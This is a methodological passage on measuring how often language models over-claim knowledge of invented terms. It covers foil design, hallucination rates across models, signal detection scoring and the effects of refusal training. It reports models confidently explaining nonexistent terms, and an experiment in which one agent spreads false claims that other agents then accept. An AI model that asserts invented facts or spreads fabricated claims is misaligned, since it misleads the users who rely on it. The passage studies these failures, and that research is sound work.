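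Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the foils, mixed with ten rare real terms, for how well formed and how specific they seemed. The foils did not differ significantly from the real terms on either rating. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because there were so few real terms and the raters hardly agreed about which terms were well formed (0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It would make sense to ask specialists, since most people can't tell whether "pericline circuit" sounds like proper geology.

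Another method builds names letter by letter. A program counts which letters tend to follow which in real names, then generates new names with the same patterns. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses statements containing such names, including a city called "Norminsk" and a noun, "dostab". The names' creators also checked them to reduce the chance that they belonged to anything real.

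Whichever method a researcher uses, respondents will falsely claim to know plausible foils more often than implausible ones. Jung and Gonen found that seven models gave more false answers about foils that were closer to the real term they came from (a correlation of .21) and about foils that a language model rated as likelier text (.19). The direction was the same in all seven models. We would expect this if claiming to know a foil is a kind of hallucination, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained, and a respondent trying to look knowledgeable might also claim plausible foils more often.

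A researcher can also raise or lower a model's score by choosing different foils. In *Vocabulary overclaiming*, Ackerman and Ellingsen (2014) made this objection to the questionnaires for people, which sometimes include "attractive distractors" chosen because they sound familiar. A false-alarm rate of 30% therefore means little on its own. It is more useful when several models have answered the same list, or when the researcher groups the foils by how close they are to real terms and reports each group separately.

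### How a foil can fail

Some foils turn out to be real. As a further check, Jung and Gonen had a model with web search look up 2,260 of their foils, and it flagged 104 of them (4.6%) as real. Leaving these out changed no rate by more than 1.2 percentage points. Real items could have a larger effect in a short questionnaire. At the same rate, a list of 30 foils would contain one or two real items, and each could add about three percentage points to the false-alarm rate of a model that correctly recognised it. An invented item can also share its name with something real. Dies and colleagues' statements include a made-up drug called "Alumil", which is also the name of a Greek aluminium company, so a model that says it has heard of Alumil is right.

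Other foils, like "cholarine", look like typing errors, and Speed's paper itself prints that word as "choraline". PhantomBench includes "constantflow element", which most readers would take for "constant flow element" with a missing space. A model that explains constant flow elements has arguably read the question sensibly. Jung and Gonen asked a model for alternative forms of the same 2,260 foils, and for 6.9% of the foils, at least one alternative appeared in Dolma. Some of the alternatives meant something different, so the true share of disguised real terms is probably lower. They also saw models answer about a different real term without mentioning the switch. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" explained the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins. Searching for near spellings as well as exact matches would catch many of these foils before use.

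A foil can also be so generic that it has a meaning even though nobody has used it as a term. Jung and Gonen give the example of "purple vegetable", which a person could explain without over-claiming. Their own invented names had some of this weakness, since raters scored them significantly lower for specificity than real names (2.6 against 3.6 out of 5).

The same problem may affect some of the medical foils. One set, based on disease names, mostly combines real words in new ways, as in "hemophilia lymphoma", while another uses single blended words such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine". When Jung and Gonen asked what the foils meant, all six models tested on the full collection gave false answers more often for the first set. The rates were 38% and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 69% and 24% for Mistral 7B. The sets differ in other ways too, but a model can at least try to work out what "hemophilia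 lymphoma" would mean, while "Clutterine" offers few clues. Foils like "Clutterine" are therefore probably better for measuring claims to knowledge rather than willingness to interpret a phrase.

An invented item can stop working as a foil once text about it appears online. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* adds that the papers credited their funding to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad". Chatbots still began to describe the condition as real,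 according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

Thunström's team planted bixonimania deliberately, but any foil in a published paper or dataset can end up in training data. Zero is then no longer the correct familiarity rating. A model trained today could accurately rate bixonimania as very familiar, as a famous hoax. Jung and Gonen plan to release their foils, which will expose them to the same risk. They also plan to release the program that generates the foils, so that other researchers can make new ones. Foils are safest when a researcher makes them after the developer has collected the model's training data and keeps them private until the test is over.

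Live web search can compromise a foil much faster. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from China in which paid services filled the web with articles promoting a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Search can also have the opposite effect. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because a search for a foil returns nothing. In both cases the answer depends on what is on the web that day, so a test of the model's own claims needs search switched off.

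### Choosing the real items

The real items need as much care as the foils, because both of the usual scores depend on them. Nearly all the real items in the human questionnaire probably appear many times in a current model's training data. If the model claims to know all of them, the researcher learns only that the items were easy. Famous real items also make the foils easy to spot, since a model could get a perfect score by rejecting anything rare in its training data.

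A better list runs from famous items to very obscure ones, so that unfamiliarity alone doesn't identify the foils. It is reasonable to sort the items by how often they appear in a large body of text. Jung and Gonen, who also compared foils with existing concepts, classed a concept as common if it appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and as rare if it appeared 15 times or fewer. These counts are only a guide to what a particular model was trained on, because most developers don't publish their training data.

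Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people claim to know more foils when the real items on the list are easy, and models might do the same if they see the whole list at once. A researcher can avoid this by asking about each item in a new conversation, which wouldn't work with people because they remember the earlier items. Or she could test for the effect by presenting the same foils among easy items and among hard ones, to see whether the model's claims change as people's did.

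Ackerman and Ellingsen also objected that people may exaggerate their knowledge of real items. A student who says she knows 110 of the 120 real items may know all 110, or she may know only 70. The usual questionnaire doesn't test which is true, so her hits mix knowledge with self-enhancement. Ackerman and Ellingsen therefore gave people an objective vocabulary test as well as asking which words they knew. The two measures agreed closely, which suggests that people's claims about real words are fairly trustworthy. But people of higher ability over-claimed slightly more than others, which earlier studies without such a test had not found.

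Checking is easier with a model because the researcher can ask it to define each real item it claimed to know and compare the answers with a reference work. An incorrect definition would be evidence of over-claiming on a real item, which a list of foils cannot provide.

### Rating, confirming and explaining

The original questionnaire's rating from 0 to 6 is useful for models because it lets them report ignorance as an ordinary answer, and nobody has to interpret the number. But it is odd to ask an AI system how familiar it is with something. Speed could get ratings only by asking the models to pretend, and by August 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had started refusing to do so. A persona's ratings may also have little to do with what the model can explain. Defining the scale by performance, from "I have no information about this" to "I can explain this in detail", might avoid these problems, but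 it would need testing.

Jung and Gonen asked direct questions in several forms instead of using a rating scale. Some were about existence, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" and "Have you heard of the term 'X'?" They also asked what X means, when it originated or where someone discovered it, and these questions take the existence of X for granted to varying degrees. "Have you heard of the term 'X'?" is the closest to the original questionnaire. It differs from asking whether the term exists, since a person can believe that a term exists without claiming to know it, but Jung and Gonen report one figure for all the existence questions.

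Their main measure is the hallucination rate, the share of answers in which the model does not abstain. On a list of foils, this is a false-alarm rate if we count answering a question about an item as claiming to know it. Six small and medium-sized open models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether an item existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Rates varied even more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, averaged over four kinds of question.

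The table shows hallucination rates for selected models on a smaller set of 1,060 invented terms. The number in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
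| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

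Larger models were not reliably more cautious. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The larger Llama model was slightly better than the smaller one at recognising that a term did not exist, but it explained nonexistent terms about twice as often. The larger model is also a later version, so size may not be the only cause of these differences.

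GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They did well on questions about whether a term exists and badly on almost all the others. GPT-OSS had lower rates when Jung and Gonen set it to reason for longer, but that comparison is unreliable because on the longer setting it often ran out of space before giving an answer, and it finished only a quarter of the questions about where a term came from.

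Newer models did not steadily improve either. Across three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, the rate for questions about meaning rose from 33% to 37% to 42% on invented terms. On invented names, it fell from 32% to 19%, then rose to 31%.

Jung and Gonen also tested models that developers had trained further in medicine or law, which bears on the finding that people who think of themselves as experts over-claim more in their own field. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated less than a general model from the same family, on 47% of questions about invented medical terms compared with 90%. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated more than the general model it came from, on 90% of questions about invented legal terms compared with 64%. Specialist training could add real knowledge, a readiness to answer like an expert, or both, and these figures don't show which.

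### What the gap between wordings implies

GPT-OSS accepted only about 4% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained more than half of them when asked what they meant. If an inflated picture of its own knowledge caused these false claims, we would expect it to claim the terms under either wording. A simpler explanation is that asking what a term means implies that the term exists, and the model answered on that assumption.

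But the size of the gap doesn't rule out a trait. People also over-claim more in some situations than in others, and psychologists still treat over-claiming as a trait because the same people tend to rank near the top each time. Narcissistic students, for example, did so even after a warning about foils. So it matters whether the models rank in the same order when the wording changes.

Jung and Gonen's rates for invented terms cover 13 models and settings, enough for a rough check. The models rank almost the same on questions about meaning as on questions about place, with a rank correlation of about .96. Their ranking on questions about existence is quite different, correlating only about .33 with meaning and .18 with place. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was among the worst on existence and among the best on place, while GPT-OSS was the reverse. The sample is small and several of the models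 are closely related, but models seem to differ consistently in how readily they answer questions that presuppose a foil, and this seems to be a poor predictor of how readily they will affirm that the foil exists.

The original questionnaire has features of both. It doesn't ask for an explanation, only a familiarity rating, but listing "entermolecule chemistry" among the things to rate suggests that it is real. We can't tell from these results which group the ratings would resemble. In people, rating invented items and answering questions about them are only modestly related, so a study of models should use both and report them separately.

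Presupposition does not fully explain the differences between wordings. Most models hallucinated less when asked "Where was X discovered?" than when asked "What does X mean?", even though the first question more strongly presupposes that X exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because a question about a place or date allows only a narrow range of answers, while a question about meaning is easier to answer with something made up. Questions about a term's etymology, uses or related concepts are similarly open, and they also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places. If Jung and Gonen are right, the effect of wording depends partly on how easy it is to invent an answer.

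### Judging free-text answers

A rating can go straight into the scoring formula, but someone has to decide whether a paragraph counts as a claim. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each answer into abstention or non-abstention. To check its labels, four people (one of the researchers and three members of their lab) labelled 120 answers. The model's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's, on a test that makes some allowance for a model being cheaper than a person. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the models under test, and it might be lenient towards answers written in its own style.

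A test of over-claiming would need to change these categories. Jung and Gonen count an answer as abstention when the model declines to give the detail but still writes as if the thing exists, for instance by explaining that a term has no particular date of origin. That is reasonable for catching invented facts, but a test of over-claiming should count such an answer as a claim, because the model has treated a foil as something it knows about. These answers were more common for well-known real concepts than for foils, but they could still lower the rates for dates and places. Jung and Gonen also count an openly tentative guess as abstention, such as suggesting what "entermolecule chemistry" might involve based on the parts of the term, and a test of over-claiming could reasonably do the same.

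Sorting answers this finely is harder for both people and models. When Jung and Gonen divided answers into six types, people agreed only moderately (0.41, on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement), and the model did no better or worse. It may be more practical to ask the judge two questions about each answer: does it treat the item as real, and does it give specific details about the item?

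An answer can also reject the foil and still contain invented facts. Asked about the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then described a different incident in 2017 that was also false. Jung and Gonen found factual errors or inventions in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read. Such answers rightly count as correct rejections in a familiarity test because the model did not claim to know the foil, so a low false-alarm rate does not imply a low rate of hallucination.

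### When others vouch for the foil

A question can only imply that a foil is real, but many models now work as agents, and the web pages, notes and messages from other agents that they read can state it outright. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reported on groups of agents in which one tries to convince the rest that an invented thing exists. They wrote 540 false claims, for example that the pop group IVE added a seventh member named Sohwa in 2024, and asked ten models to accept each claim, reject it or say they were uncertain.

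Asked directly, the models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of the claims. These rates are low partly because Yu and colleagues had removed claims that a small model accepted without any help. They then put six copies of a model in a network and told one to promote a claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web that all six could search. After ten rounds, the other five accepted between 33.7% and 96.0% of the claims, depending on the model and on which copies could message which others. Averaged over three kinds of network, acceptance rose from 2.6% to 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and from 0.6% to 39.9% for Claude Opus 5.

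The articles caused most of the acceptance. With the small model Qwen3-8B, searching the simulated web without any conversation between agents produced 85.0% acceptance, while conversation without search produced 27.5%. A reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence only reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%.

Not all of this should be called over-claiming. An agent that finds several articles about a new band member, Sohwa, has some reason to believe she exists, and a person who had read the same articles could say he had heard of her without exaggerating his knowledge. This justification is weaker for claims that cannot be true, such as one about a largest prime number. Four Qwen models still ended up accepting 82.4% of the impossible claims, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible ones. But even for the impossible claims, the error seems to come from relying too much on other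 sources rather than from overestimating one's own knowledge.

Researchers who want to measure what a model claims on its own therefore have to ask about each item without search results, saved notes or messages from other agents. The resulting score may poorly predict how often the same model accepts invented things when it works with other agents.

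## Scoring the answers

After deciding which answers count as claims, a researcher calculates two rates for each respondent. The hit rate (H) is the share of real items the respondent claimed to know, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of foils, or nonexistent items, the respondent claimed to know. The researcher then uses signal detection theory to convert these rates into the accuracy index and the bias index. The bias index rises with knowledge as well as with readiness to claim, so a model can score as a greater over-claimer than a group of students while claiming fewer foils.

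### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose every item on the list feels familiar to some degree. Foils feel less familiar on average than real items, but a foil like "cholarine" may feel quite familiar, and some real items feel unfamiliar. On a graph with familiarity along the horizontal axis, the foils form one bell curve and the real items form an overlapping one to its right. The respondent claims to know every item above some threshold of familiarity. For a language model, "familiarity" can mean whatever quantity makes a claim more likely, whether or not the model feels anything.

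The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The function Φ(x) gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) = .50 and Φ(1) = .84. Its inverse, z, converts a share back to a point, so z(.50) = 0, z(.84) = 1 and z(.16) = −1. Excel computes z with NORM.S.INV and R with qnorm.

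Place the mean of the foil curve at 0 and call the threshold k. The false-alarm rate is the part of the foil curve above the threshold, so F = 1 − Φ(k), which means that z(F) = −k. If the mean of the real items lies a distance d′ to the right, then H = Φ(d′ − k), and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the accuracy index:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The bias index is half the sum:

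bias = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The bias score is the distance from the respondent's threshold up to the midpoint between the curves for real items and foils. A score of zero means the respondent misses real items and claims foils at the same rate. A positive score means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the respondent claims foils at a higher rate than it misses real items.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people on a face-memory test. The first recognises 84% of the faces she saw earlier and wrongly says she recognises 16% of new ones. The second has rates of 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of her answers right and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0.

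The sign of the bias index causes confusion. Most textbooks use the criterion, c, which is the same number with the opposite sign, so a high c means caution. Paulhus and colleagues reversed the sign so that a high score means more claiming. Wixted gives the second person a c of −1 in the text, but the formula he prints later would give +1. Recomputing the index from H and F is the safest way to compare scores from different papers.

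The group rates from the main 2003 study, H = .44 and F = .25, can serve as a worked example. Since z(.44) = −0.151 and z(.25) = −0.674, they give d′ = 0.52 and bias = −0.41. As a group, the students were not very good at telling real items from foils, and they leaned towards caution. (These figures are only an illustration, because the researchers scored each student separately.)

### Why Paulhus chose this index

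Paulhus and colleagues wanted to use all the answers rather than count only foil claims. They also thought the false-alarm rate would confuse over-claiming with accurate reports of knowledge, because it often correlates substantially with the hit rate, although they got similar results with it.

This is a strange reason for preferring the bias index, because the index includes the hit rate, and averaging F with H can't remove the effect of knowledge on F. Their actual safeguard against this was to hold accuracy constant in their regressions, and they advise others to do the same before using bias to predict anything. Paulhus and Harms also concluded from the first trial of the questionnaire that bias scores reflected both ability and self-enhancement.

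They had a better argument against beta, the most popular measure of bias in signal detection work. Beta compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold, and its logarithm equals −d′ times the bias index. It therefore approaches its neutral value as d′ approaches zero, wherever the threshold is. Someone who can't tell real items from foils and claims 90% of both has a high bias index of +1.28, but their d′ is 0, so their beta is neutral. This makes beta unsuitable for an over-claiming test, which has to work for people who know little about the topic.

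The formulas need yes-or-no answers, but the questionnaire collects ratings from 0 to 6. Paulhus and colleagues therefore scored each student six times, first counting any rating above 0 as a claim, then any rating above 1, and so on up to any rating above 5. They averaged the six results, so the final score reflects the difference between a student who gives cholarine a 1 and one who gives it a 6.

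Averaging across cutoffs could distort the score of a model that uses only part of the scale. For example, suppose two models claim the same 98 of 100 real items and the same 8 of 50 foils, but one rates everything it claims 6 and the other rates everything it claims 1. The first model scores +0.53 at every cutoff. The second scores +0.53 at the lowest cutoff but has no claims at the other five, so its scores there depend on a standard correction for rates of zero, and its average drops to about −1.95. Some difference between the models is reasonable, but most of this difference comes from the correction, so researchers should report the score at the lowest cutoff separately.

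Lechuga and Jones (2024), in *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, instead treat a low d′ as high over-claiming. By their scoring, a person who claims 10% of the real items and 5% of the foils (d′ = 0.36) over-claims more than the students did, although she claims hardly anything. Results from studies that use d′ can't be pooled with results from studies that use the bias index, because the two scores measure different things.

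### How knowledge raises the bias index

The hypothetical model claims to know 98 of 100 real items and 8 of 50 foils, so H = .98 and F = .16. Since z(.98) = 2.054 and z(.16) = −0.994, d′ is 3.05 and the bias index is +0.53. The students claimed 25% of the foils and had a bias index of −0.41. By this index, which Paulhus and colleagues used to define over-claiming, the model over-claims much more than the students, even though it claims a smaller share of the foils.

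The reason becomes clear if we put z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k into the formula for bias:

bias = [(d′ − k) − k] / 2 = d′/2 − k

Each additional unit of d′ raises the bias index by half a unit, even if the threshold doesn't move. More knowledge shifts the curve for real items to the right, which also shifts the midpoint between the curves to the right. The unchanged threshold is then lower relative to the midpoint, so the index indicates a greater readiness to claim.

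The table separates the two influences. The last two rows are hypothetical variations on the first two.

| Respondent | H | F | d′ | k | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, group rates | .44 | .25 | 0.52 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Invented model | .98 | .16 | 3.05 | 0.99 | +0.53 |
| Students' threshold, model's knowledge | .99 | .25 | 3.05 | 0.67 | +0.85 |
| Same model, more obscure real items | .50 | .16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.49 |

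The model's threshold is 0.99 and the students' is 0.67, so the model's higher score comes entirely from knowledge. In the last row, the researcher kept the foils but replaced the real items with harder ones. The model behaves as before, but its score falls by about one unit and it now appears slightly more cautious than the students.

With a d′ of 3.05, the model could have kept both kinds of error down to about 6% by placing its threshold at the midpoint. Instead it claimed 16% of the foils and missed only 2% of the real items, so the bias index is correct to show a lean towards claiming. But the index measures only how the model balances the two kinds of error. Someone who reads that a model over-claims more than students do will assume that it claims to know more nonexistent things, which is false here.

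### Perfect scores

Language models may often claim every real item or reject every foil, and the formulas then fail because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compares two common corrections. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate that rate. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any rate is extreme.

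Suppose a model gets a perfect score on the original questionnaire, claiming all 120 real items and none of the 30 foils. The 1/(2N) rule changes H to 119.5/120, or .996, and F to 0.5/30, or .017. The z values are then 2.64 and −2.13, so the bias index is about +0.25. The log-linear rule gives almost the same result. The model has made no errors, but it gets a positive over-claiming score only because the list contains four times as many real items as foils, and the score would be zero if the numbers were equal.

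Unequal numbers of real and nonexistent items also distort the accuracy index. A model that claims to know all 150 items has shown no ability to tell the two kinds apart, but after correction its d′ is about 0.5, nearly the same as the students' 0.52.

In simulations, Chen, Daly and colleagues (*Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, 2024) found that the corrections distort estimates of d′, and that the number of trials and task difficulty can too. Wixted argues that if many respondents have extreme rates, the test is at fault, and making a better one is preferable to repairing the scores. For language models, that would usually mean adding harder real items and more tempting foils.

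### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to report F and k beside the bias index, so that readers can see that the hypothetical model claimed fewer foils than the students. But k is the false-alarm rate in another unit, so, like that rate, it depends on how tempting the foils are and does not measure exaggeration about real items.

A researcher could instead match the real items to each model's knowledge, so that all the models have a similar d′. Differences in bias would then reflect differences in threshold. She would first have to find out what each model knows, preferably by asking for definitions separately, because choosing items using the same answers she later scores would distort the result. Each model would also have its own list of items, so accuracy scores could not be compared across models.

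Giving every model the same obscure real items is simpler and moves hit rates away from 100%. Scores near that ceiling are very unstable. If the invented model claimed 99 real items instead of 98, its bias index would rise by 0.14, more than three times the 0.04 rise from claiming a ninth foil. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain which obscure items were in a model's training data, so a claim to know one may itself be an exaggeration.

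Another option is to control for the hit rate statistically. Paulhus and colleagues suggest partialling the hit rate out of the false-alarm rate, which removes the part of the false-alarm rate that the hit rate can predict. In their fourth study, this raised the correlation between foil claims and self-esteem from .17 to .26. But this method requires a sample of respondents, so it can't correct the score of a single model, and with a dozen models the correction would be very uncertain.

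Controlling for accuracy is riskier with models than with people. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different task, in which models had to say whether they had generated a word pair themselves or received it. All the models had near-perfect hit rates, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. If hit rates were also near-perfect in a familiarity test, the accuracy and bias indices would both depend only on false alarms, and controlling for accuracy would remove all the variation in bias.

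The most informative remedy is to plot the full receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Ratings from 0 to 6 provide six points on it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen real item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen foil, with ties counted as half. For tests of whether people can spot misinformation, Higham recommends this area over the difference between mean ratings, which also depends on how people use the rating scale.

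A researcher who has access to a model's output probabilities can get a finer curve without asking for ratings. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a text was by a human or an AI and used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers as a graded score. This was useful because in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The log probabilities of "familiar" and "unfamiliar" could be used the same way here, but some commercial developers don't make these probabilities available. The area under the curve doesn't measure bias, so the researcher still has to mark the point on the curve where the model's actual answers fall.

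The curve can also be used to test the assumption that the two distributions are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, analysed 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small models, using the probability of each answer as the measure of evidence. The distribution was wider for correct answers than for incorrect answers in all 42 conditions. Equal widths give a line with a slope of 1 on a plot of z(H) against z(F), but the slopes for the two instruction-tuned models were mostly between 0.5 and 0.65.

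This was not a familiarity test, but if real items and foils behave as its items did, d′ depends on the threshold, k. With a slope of 0.6, raising k by one unit adds 0.4 to d′, so a model that only became more cautious would appear to know more. Researchers can fit a version of the theory that allows unequal widths, but they need several points on the curve.

### How precise the scores are

A list with few foils gives an imprecise false-alarm rate. If a model claims 5 of 30 foils, the observed rate is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 34%. Even a model that claims none of the 30 could have a true rate as high as 11%. The invented model's 8 out of 50 gives an interval from 8% to 29%, which includes the students' 25%. Its bias index of +0.53 has an interval of roughly +0.2 to +0.9. More of that uncertainty comes from the hit rate than from the false-alarm rate, because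 z changes rapidly near 100%.

Estimating the false-alarm rate to within five percentage points would take about 200 foils. Answering that many would exhaust a student, but a model can do it easily, and a program can generate the foils.

These intervals assume that the foils are a random sample of independent items. Foils made from the same real term or name pattern are likely to get the same response, so fifty foils from five patterns provide less information than fifty unrelated ones. Laubrock dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related texts to compute confidence intervals. A researcher can resample families of foils in the same way.

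An average over all the foils can also hide large differences between kinds of foil. On a list with equal numbers of single-word blends and recombined phrases, a model that claims to know 2% of the blends and 30% of the phrases has the same overall rate as a model that claims to know 16% of each. Only the second result suggests a general tendency to over-claim, which is another reason to calculate a separate rate for each kind of foil.

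### Why thirty runs are not thirty respondents

A model's answers can vary between runs because the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. It is therefore worth asking each question several times. If the invented model answers each of the 50 foil questions 30 times, an overall rate of 16% could mean that it claims to know the same 8 foils every time, or that it claims to know every foil on about one run in six. The first pattern suggests that something about those 8 foils prompts the claims, while the second suggests that all the foils prompt them about equally.

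Treating the resulting 1,500 answers as independent observations would be a mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, quotes Miller's warning that pooling repeated answers to the same question violates the assumption of independent draws. Miller's solution is to average the answers to each question and compute the standard error from those averages.

The design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* attributes to Kish, shows how much difference this makes. With n answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the number of independent observations is the number of answers divided by 1 + ρ(n − 1). For 30 runs and a correlation of .8, the divisor is 24.2, so 1,500 answers are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. The confidence interval then runs from about 7% to 25%, instead of the 14% to 18% calculated from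 the raw count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and treats the answers to a prompt and all its paraphrases as one group. For one of its measurements, counting the answers separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

Even a correct interval of this kind describes only one model. Psychologists linked over-claiming to narcissism by comparing people with different histories and personalities, whereas thirty runs of one model share the same parameters and training. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says that runs in fresh conversations may be independent draws from a model's possible answers, but that they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. A correlation between bias and a narcissism score across the thirty runs would show that two random fluctuations go together, not that models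 with more of one trait have more of the other.

Giving each run a different persona doesn't solve this. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that characters simulated by one model are not independent, and that even separate models are not fully independent. Three sizes of Qwen, for example, are closely related.

What counts as a respondent depends on the researcher's claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats the model as the unit when a study compares models, the prompt when it compares prompts, and the session when it checks reliability. For a study with many sessions and items, he recommends a statistical model that allows for variation in both. He advises treating comparisons of fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only.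 Larger panels can still be too small. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

The threshold also depends on both the model and the prompt. In Laubrock's study, the base version of OLMo 2, an open model, labeled 89% of a set of short messages as AI-written when the two answer options were in one order, and 0% when the order was reversed. A bias index from a single prompt could mostly reflect the order of the options, so a researcher should try both orders and several wordings.

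Temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, also affects the scores. Cacioli expected it to change only the threshold, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15. The share of correct answers fell, so this increase does not reflect greater knowledge. Two models tested at different temperatures may therefore differ on both indices for reasons unrelated to self-enhancement.

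### What to report

- The numbers of real items and foils, and how many of each the model claimed at the lowest cutoff.
- H, F, d′, k and the bias index, with the formula and sign of the bias index and any correction for extreme rates.
- How the researcher chose the real items, with a warning if the hit rate is close to 100%.
- The false-alarm rate for each kind of foil.
- Confidence intervals that treat items, or families of related items, as the units.
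- The number of runs per item, the temperature, the exact prompts, the order of the answer options, the model version and the date.
- The number of models and how they are related, if the study makes a claim about models in general.
- The full ROC curve, with the model's actual answers marked on it, where ratings or probabilities allow.

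## How refusal training changes the score

When a model answers "I'm not familiar with that", the researcher counts the item as unclaimed. Refusal training makes such answers more common, so it can lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate without changing what the model knows. The effect on the over-claiming score depends on which items the model abstains on.

### Why models guess, and how developers teach them to stop

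Most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of naming the right birthday can therefore expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from abstaining, and guessing is still the better choice at 1%. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help, because the many tests that penalise abstention would outweigh them. They would rather change the scoring of existing tests.

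Suppose a developer instead gives 0.3 points for abstaining. The model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. A reward of 0.6 would raise that cutoff to 60%, so in signal detection terms, the developer chooses the model's threshold by setting the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models with an adjustable reward of this kind. Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

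Models also learn when to answer by imitating examples. In supervised fine-tuning, an early part of post-training, developers train the base model to reproduce written answers. Some of these answers contain facts the model never learned, so fine-tuning trains it to make claims beyond its knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried removing those facts. They split each training answer into separate claims, asked the base model five questions about each factual claim, and deleted those it could not recall consistently. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a refusal.

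They then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. A small Qwen 3 model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and the same model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times. In the biographies the models did write, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% with the original answers to 56% with the rewritten ones.

The refusals in the training data were only part of the cause. Becker and colleagues trained three more versions on the same number of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), varying the share of factual claims in the answers that were known to the base model. The version trained entirely on known claims refused 214 biography requests, the one trained on half known and half unknown claims refused 13, and the one trained on unknown claims refused 4. The answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained,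 and the experiment used one small model. Still, it seems that training on confident answers beyond a model's knowledge can cancel out the effect of refusal examples.

### Three answers that look alike

A model can leave a nonexistent item such as cholarine unclaimed by replying that it does not exist, that the model has no information about it, or that as an AI the model isn't "familiar" with anything. The first reply is a judgement about the world, and the second is a report about the model's own knowledge. The third would apply equally to real items such as photons, so it reveals nothing about cholarine. The GPT models Speed tested gave the third kind of reply to personality questions until she asked them to pretend to be human.

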